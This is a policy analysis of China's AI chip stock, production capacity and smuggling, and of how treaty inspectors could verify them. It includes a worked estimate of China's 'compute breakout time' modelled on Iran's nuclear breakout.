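Epoch AI based these times largely on companies outside China, and a government in a hurry might be faster. The American company xAI built Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. The estimate for a new chip factory includes years of permits and preparation. Construction alone has taken about two and a half years in the United States, and a government that could waive the permits might come closer to that.

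Stored tools could also make an upgrade much faster. Epoch AI's two-year estimate includes 12 to 18 months of waiting for the manufacturer to deliver the equipment. A factory that already had the equipment would need only the remaining 6 to 12 months to install it and raise yields. Its first additional chips would come some months after that.

The time needed for new HBM lines is harder to estimate. CXMT is forecast to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month to 30,000 during 2026, which implies that a company with a working memory factory can multiply its output within a year. Patel and colleagues think that CXMT can manage without some of the restricted tools by running older ones more slowly, and that Japanese suppliers can still sell it the equipment for drilling connections through the dies. CXMT could also leave some of the drilling and stacking to the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu,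 which are building lines for it. If the new lines start with low yields, as new lines usually do, output will grow more slowly than wafer starts.

The biggest unknown is the factories that companies have already begun. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues believe it owns and runs a network of new chip factories, and they cite reports that these could together produce more than SMIC, China's leading chip factory, by 2026. IDC's and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's 2026 chips show no such jump, but the factories could matter in later years.

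Iran could add enrichment capacity in much smaller steps than a chipmaker can add production. Each new cascade of about 170 centrifuges began to contribute within days of starting up, even if the rest of the plant wasn't ready. At its fastest, Iran installed about 500 centrifuges a month. A chip factory needs a complete set of tools before it can finish any wafers, and extra logic wafers can't become finished AI chips without enough memory and packaging. This makes a sudden increase in chip output less likely than a sudden increase in enrichment. An analyst estimating a breakout of under a year can usually ignore factories that are still only planned.

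### China's lithography machines

Lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, are the hardest chipmaking tools for China to replace. SMIC makes its best chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print finer patterns in fewer steps. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the Dutch company ASML is still the only manufacturer of EUV machines and that export rules keep them out of China.

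In 2026 China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print smaller patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described this as a move towards limited commercial use. The goal is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). At that rate, the machines will not expand China's chip output much. They would matter more if ASML could no longer sell DUV machines to China. In 2025 Patel and colleagues noted that China could still buy an ASML model capable of making 7-nanometre chips.

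EUV is much further off. China has a prototype, but James reported in August that it had not made any chips. In October, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but did not say when it would be ready, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). That autumn, the startup Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company will need another three to five years to commercialise the technology.

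The light sources in ASML's early EUV machines delivered up to 11 watts in 2012, while a later generation began at 125 to 150 watts. Langdao's figure may also overstate its machine's usable power, because the company seems to measure the light where it is produced rather than after it is collected. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030. Until then, a breakout estimate can reasonably assume that SMIC's factories will use DUV.

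### What outsiders can see

Governments can use satellite images and intelligence to learn broadly what another state is doing, including its investments in compute and power, without that state's help, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They consider these methods of little use for finding out what the state's chips are computing.

Equipment sales give the earliest warning. A tool ordered today may not produce its first chips for two years, and suppliers' accounts show how much they sell to China. For several Japanese suppliers, China accounts for well over 40% of revenue. But sales totals do not identify the factory or the kind of chip, and because factories can store tools, a purchase may not soon lead to more output. As Chinese toolmakers replace foreign ones, fewer sales will appear in foreign suppliers' accounts.

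Memory made in China is also harder to count than imported memory. Analysts could count China's 13 million HBM stacks because a few foreign companies had made them. For CXMT's own stacks, they have to estimate how many wafers it processes, how many stacks each wafer yields and how many of those stacks work.

Mismatched trade records can point to smuggled chips. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not show who has them now.

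By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that smugglers were not bringing in enough to meet demand. Because demand was also growing quickly, the price rise is only weak evidence about the size of the stock.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. At 1,400 watts per chip, half for the chip itself and half for the rest of the site, 165,000 H100s would draw about 230 megawatts. A secret centrifuge plant would be far smaller and draw a tiny fraction of that. But it is hard to tell from power use whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. To test their proposals against a pessimistic case, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread a training run across many smaller sites with little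 loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to monitor small data centres too.

The MIRI treaty proposal from Scher and colleagues would combine these signals with mandatory reporting, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Once inspectors had located the existing chips, they would track new ones from the factory onward. The plan depends on there being few factories to watch, and Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder if chip production spreads to more companies and countries.

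Much of the available evidence also arrives too late to serve as a warning. According to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but the public learnt of this most of a year later. Such late evidence helps analysts correct their estimate of China's stock, but it would not help a government stop a 100-day training run.

### Estimated chips and measured uranium

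IAEA inspectors in Iran could measure the declared uranium themselves. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the June 2025 bombing. Its inspectors aimed to notice if even one significant quantity of declared material went missing.

The estimates of China's chips are far less precise than that. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide, about eight times the number needed for a Grok 4-sized run in 100 days. An inspectorate starting from such figures could not claim to notice the loss of enough chips for one such run.

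The least certain figure is the number of chips that Chinese companies rent. Most of these chips are in data centres outside China, and the operators know who their customers are. King writes that if the providers track how much they rent to Chinese companies, they do not share the figure with the public or, as far as King knows, with the American government. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies and got no figures. The United States could reduce this uncertainty without China's agreement by requiring the companies to identify and report their customers.

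Export controls have also made China's stock harder to measure. Between late 2022 and late 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as its best chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites reporting that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling during that time. After Washington banned those chips, smuggling grew, and chips that would have appeared in Nvidia's accounts had to be estimated instead. The high estimate for legal imports is 1.4 times the low one, while for smuggled chips it is more than five times the low one. Allowing more legal sales would make China's stock easier to count but would probably also make it larger.

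The lower a treaty sets its limit on training runs, the smaller the hidden stocks of chips that inspectors have to find. One grey-market seller described a single order for 2,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would need more than 22 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, so inspectors concerned only with runs of that size would not need to find them. The draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the same chips would reach that limit in less than three weeks.

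Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put special verification hardware in data centres and use a jointly checked data centre to examine records without exposing secrets. The supply chain that such a system would have to cover is growing. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies towards a goal of over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Inspectors who began after that goal was met would have many more Chinese suppliers and factories to monitor than inspectors who began now.

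## A worked estimate of compute breakout time

An analyst can work out a compute breakout time from a threshold, a stock of chips and an output rate. The estimate below does this for China, but only as an illustration. Nobody appears to have published such a figure, and the organisations that supplied the inputs have not endorsed the result.

### The formula and its inputs

T = L + W + I + D

T is the compute breakout time. L is the production lag, the time before newly started wafers become finished chips. W is the wait until the state has enough chips, I the time to install them and D the length of the training run. The wait ends when the usable stock S plus the chips made since the start reaches N, the number the run needs. If output is a constant R chips a year, then

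W = (N − S) / R

If S is larger than N, both W and L are zero. L is also zero for factories already running, because they deliver chips every month from wafers they started earlier. The lag matters only when a state starts production from nothing or adds new lines.

The usable stock is the hardest input to justify. By the end of 2026, China will have chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s (H100e) that are reasonably good at training, but many companies own them. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumed that 20% of the compute China used in late 2024 went to developing artificial general intelligence. Applying that share to the 2.3 million gives 460,000 H100e. This is a rough proxy for the usable stock because Dean's figure also covers rented chips and doesn't show how many chips are in one cluster.

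The installation time comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page about a data centre in Inner Mongolia that the group tracks by satellite. The page allows three months to install AI servers in a finished building.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and ten times that | Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 |
| Run length (D) | 100 days | Assumption |
| Utilisation | 35% of 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e | Assumption, close to Meta's 38% for Llama 3.1 |
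| Chips needed (N) | 165,000 and 1.65 million H100e | Calculated from the three rows above |
| Output (R) | 880,000 or 115,000 H100e a year | Epoch AI |
| Usable stock (S) | None, then 460,000 H100e | ChinaTalk, Epoch AI, Dean |
| Production lag (L) | Five months from nothing, otherwise zero | Epoch AI |
| Installation (I) | Three months | Epoch AI |

The higher output figure is everything Huawei will make in 2026. The lower one is what it could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at nearly 200 times the lower figure, and 23 million divided by 200 is 115,000. Counting the individual chips gives almost the same number, 120,000.

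### Starting with no chips

Suppose first that China had no AI chips at all, and no half-finished wafers either.

| Output a year | Chips needed | Wait for chips | Whole breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880,000 | 165,000 | 2.3 months | 13.5 months |
| 880,000 | 1.65 million | 22.5 months | 34 months |
| 115,000 | 165,000 | 17 months | 28.5 months |
| 115,000 | 1.65 million | 14.3 years | 15.3 years |

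Neither output figure is a steady rate. Huawei's 880,000 H100e depends partly on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out during 2026. It also includes 380,000 H100e from the Ascend 950PR, which is poor at training. Without that chip, output is 500,000 H100e and the two waits become 4 months and 3.3 years.

On the other hand, China has suppliers other than Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in total, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. The other makers' chips are weaker, and by ChinaTalk's figures they add a little under 30% to Huawei's computing power.

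The wait of 14 years comes from insisting that the run finish in 100 days. The larger run needs 165 million chip-days, and a state could supply them with fewer chips over a longer time. If it gathers chips at a constant rate and then trains, the total is shortest when it spends equal time on each:

shortest wait plus run = 2 × √(chip-days needed / chips made per day)

At 115,000 H100e a year, or 315 a day, the breakout time is four years. China would spend two years gathering about 228,000 H100e and two years using them. Epoch AI also believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. If every chip joined the run as soon as it left the factory, the breakout time would fall to 2.8 years.

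A company would not choose so long a run, but a state aiming at a fixed number of FLOP might. The square root also makes the result less sensitive to errors. If an analyst's estimate of output is wrong by a factor of four, the shortest time is wrong by a factor of two, whereas the same error in centrifuge capacity would change a uranium breakout time by a factor of four.

### Adding the chips China already has

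The usable stock of 460,000 H100e is nearly three times what the smaller run needs. There would be enough even if only 8% of the 2.3 million training chips were usable. Breakout time therefore includes only installation and the run.

If the chips had to move to a finished building with power, the breakout would take a little over six months. If the building had to be constructed first, it would take 21 to 27 months, including a 100-day run. That range is based on Huawei's earlier buildings at Horinger, which took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, and a similar one at Wuhu, for which Epoch AI estimates 550 days.

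China could also leave chips where they are and train at a single site. The Huawei site at Horinger had an estimated 81,000 H100e in August 2026 and should have about 104,000 by late December. At 35% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's, the smaller target, would take about 204 days with 81,000 H100e and 159 days with 104,000.

The estimate's weak point is the 35% utilisation. Horinger appears to use Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascends. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, but says developers can train on them at a higher cost when they can't get Western chips. At 20% utilisation, Horinger's 81,000 would need almost a year.

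There is some evidence that Chinese developers are getting past these problems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. But Meituan is reporting on its own work, and the parameter count isn't enough to determine how much compute the training took.

Iran's 60% enriched uranium shortened its breakout time in the same way, to about 18 hours of enrichment for one weapon in May 2025. China would not need to make more chips for the smaller run, but the run would still take months on the sites outsiders know about. It would take 36 days if China connected all 460,000 H100e in one cluster, while more factories would not shorten it.

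For the larger target, China would still be 1.19 million H100e short. At 880,000 a year, closing that gap would take 16 months, and the whole breakout would take about 23 months. China would also have to spread the run over several sites, because 1.65 million H100e is more than the world's largest known data centre held in November 2026.

Imports could remove the wait. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, US exports of three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s are nearly twice what the larger run needs.

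### When output and the frontier both grow

Constant output is a poor assumption for domestic memory. Epoch AI's forecast of just under a million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028 implies growth of about 2.9 times a year. If output starts at R₀ and multiplies by g each year, the chips made after t years are

R₀ × (g^t − 1) / ln g

With no starting stock, the smaller target now takes 10 months instead of 17, and the larger one takes 2.6 years instead of 14.

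Frontier training compute is also growing, so the next table assumes that the number of chips needed grows at the same rate, fivefold a year. It shows when China would have enough chips for a 100-day training run at the frontier, not counting the time to install them and complete the run.

| Usable stock at the start | Output a year | Frontier run starts at 165,000 H100e | Frontier run starts at 1.65 million H100e |
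|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115,000, growing 2.9× | Never | Never |
| None | 880,000, constant | From month 4 to month 13 | Never |
| 460,000 | 115,000, growing 2.9× | Already there, until month 10 | Never |
| 460,000 | 880,000, constant | Already there, until month 18 | Never |
| 2.3 million | 115,000, growing 2.9× | Already there, until month 21 | Already there, until month 3 |

China either has enough chips early or never catches up, because the frontier grows faster than China's chip output. This holds even in the optimistic case in Epoch AI's Huawei report, which assumes that Chinese factories start two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which implies that its output grows 3.5 to 4.2 times a year from 2028.

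That would roughly keep pace if frontier runs also kept getting longer, since the number of chips they need would then grow only 3.6-fold a year. But Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach their economic limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

The frontier could also slow down. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3x a year. If frontier runs grew at that rate from 165,000 H100e, a stock of 460,000 H100e with domestic memory would be enough for 16 months instead of 10.

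The largest runs of 2026 fall between the two columns. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra amount to about 250,000 H100e. A Chinese developer with all 460,000 could match that on paper. The 400,000 chips that Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects for the next run would amount to at least a million H100e, which that developer could not match. The result of this calculation therefore changes from "already there" to "never" in about one generation of models. CSIS is somewhat more optimistic and thinks China could possibly keep pace as American clusters grow to 300,000–500,000 chips.

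### Ranking the inputs

The 23-month case is the baseline for comparing the inputs. It assumes the larger target, a usable stock of 460,000 H100e, and output of 880,000 H100e a year from factories already running. Each row of the table changes one input and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Range tried | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A third of the baseline to five times the baseline | 7.5 months to 9.4 years |
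| Output | 880,000 to 115,000 H100e a year, both constant | 23 months to 10.9 years |
| Usable share of the stock | 100% to 10% | 6 to 26 months |
| Utilisation | 40% to 20% | 20 to 39 months |
| Run length | 8.6 months to 100 days | 14 to 23 months |
| Production lag | None to five months | 23 to 28 months |
| Data centre | Ready, or a two-year project begun on the first day | 23 to 27 months |

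The threshold affects the estimate most, and the range tested is modest. A threshold of a third of the baseline corresponds to one year of algorithmic progress, and five times the baseline to one year of growth in frontier training compute. An analyst who mistakenly used last year's threshold could be wrong by that much.

Output is the second most important input only if it never grows. If it starts at 115,000 and follows Epoch AI's forecast, the breakout takes 34 months, and output matters less than the usable share of the stock. The 40% utilisation figure is Dean's assumption, and the 20% figure is a guess at how badly Chinese chips might perform. The 8.6-month run is the longest that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense, and it also happens to give the shortest breakout in this case.

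Changing the compute threshold alone shifts the Chinese estimate by a factor of 15. Competing estimates of Iran's breakout time differed by a factor of three or less in 2011, mid-2020 and 2022–2023, when inspectors had access. The pause proposal in *AI breakout time* allows for an error of about that size.

Iran's breakout time became about as uncertain as this estimate once inspectors lost track of its uranium. For a single hidden cascade of IR-6 centrifuges, the time is about 40 times longer if Iran cannot recover its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors could narrow that range by finding the uranium. Counting China's chips would narrow the ranges in the rows for stock and output, but analysts would still have to choose a threshold.

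### The data a serious estimate would need

**Yields.** SMIC knows how many of its logic dies work, and the packaging companies know how many finished chips do. Neither publishes the figures, which would reveal much about their costs and technology. Inspectors would not need them if they could count the working chips that leave the packaging plants, since that count already reflects every earlier loss. The treaty commentary in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* offers a ban on producing new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and stopping smuggling prove infeasible. R in the formula would then be zero, and a breakout would depend on the stock of existing chips.

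**HBM output.** CXMT and XMC know how much HBM they make, but outsiders have only forecasts. Public disclosure can help even without inspections. Epoch AI's estimates for the Chinese chip designer Cambricon draw on an annual report that gives total units produced and sold, but for Huawei it has to combine outside analysts' estimates. An inspector could count finished memory stacks at CXMT and XMC but would miss smuggled ones.

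Nobody outside China has a full list of how many AI chips each Chinese owner holds, and possibly nobody inside does either. Nvidia knows its legal buyers, Huawei knows its customers, and each company knows what it has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, but it groups those companies together. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little of the country's infrastructure is visible.

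Beijing could probably compile the list more easily than any foreign government. Reselling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes, so owners have less reason to hide them from Chinese authorities. Foreign inspectors could count the chips at declared sites. Without access, analysts can still learn something about large sites from satellite images. Epoch AI judged that one Horinger building was running because images showed its cooling fans turning and cars parked in front.

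**Utilisation.** Only the developers know what fraction of its chips' peak speed a training run achieves, and inspectors would need the run's logs to check the figure. But a foreign government could buy some Ascend chips and measure their performance on a standard training job, much as the United States reportedly tested its own cascade of IR-1 centrifuges. ChinaTalk considers the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question until they are independently rated.

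**Run sizes.** The developers also know how much compute their training runs used, and cloud companies' billing records could be used to check the figures of those that rent. Little of this information is public, even for American companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total computing capacity over several years. It reported that capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Since the largest known runs are American, the US government could require developers to report the size of their runs without China's cooperation.
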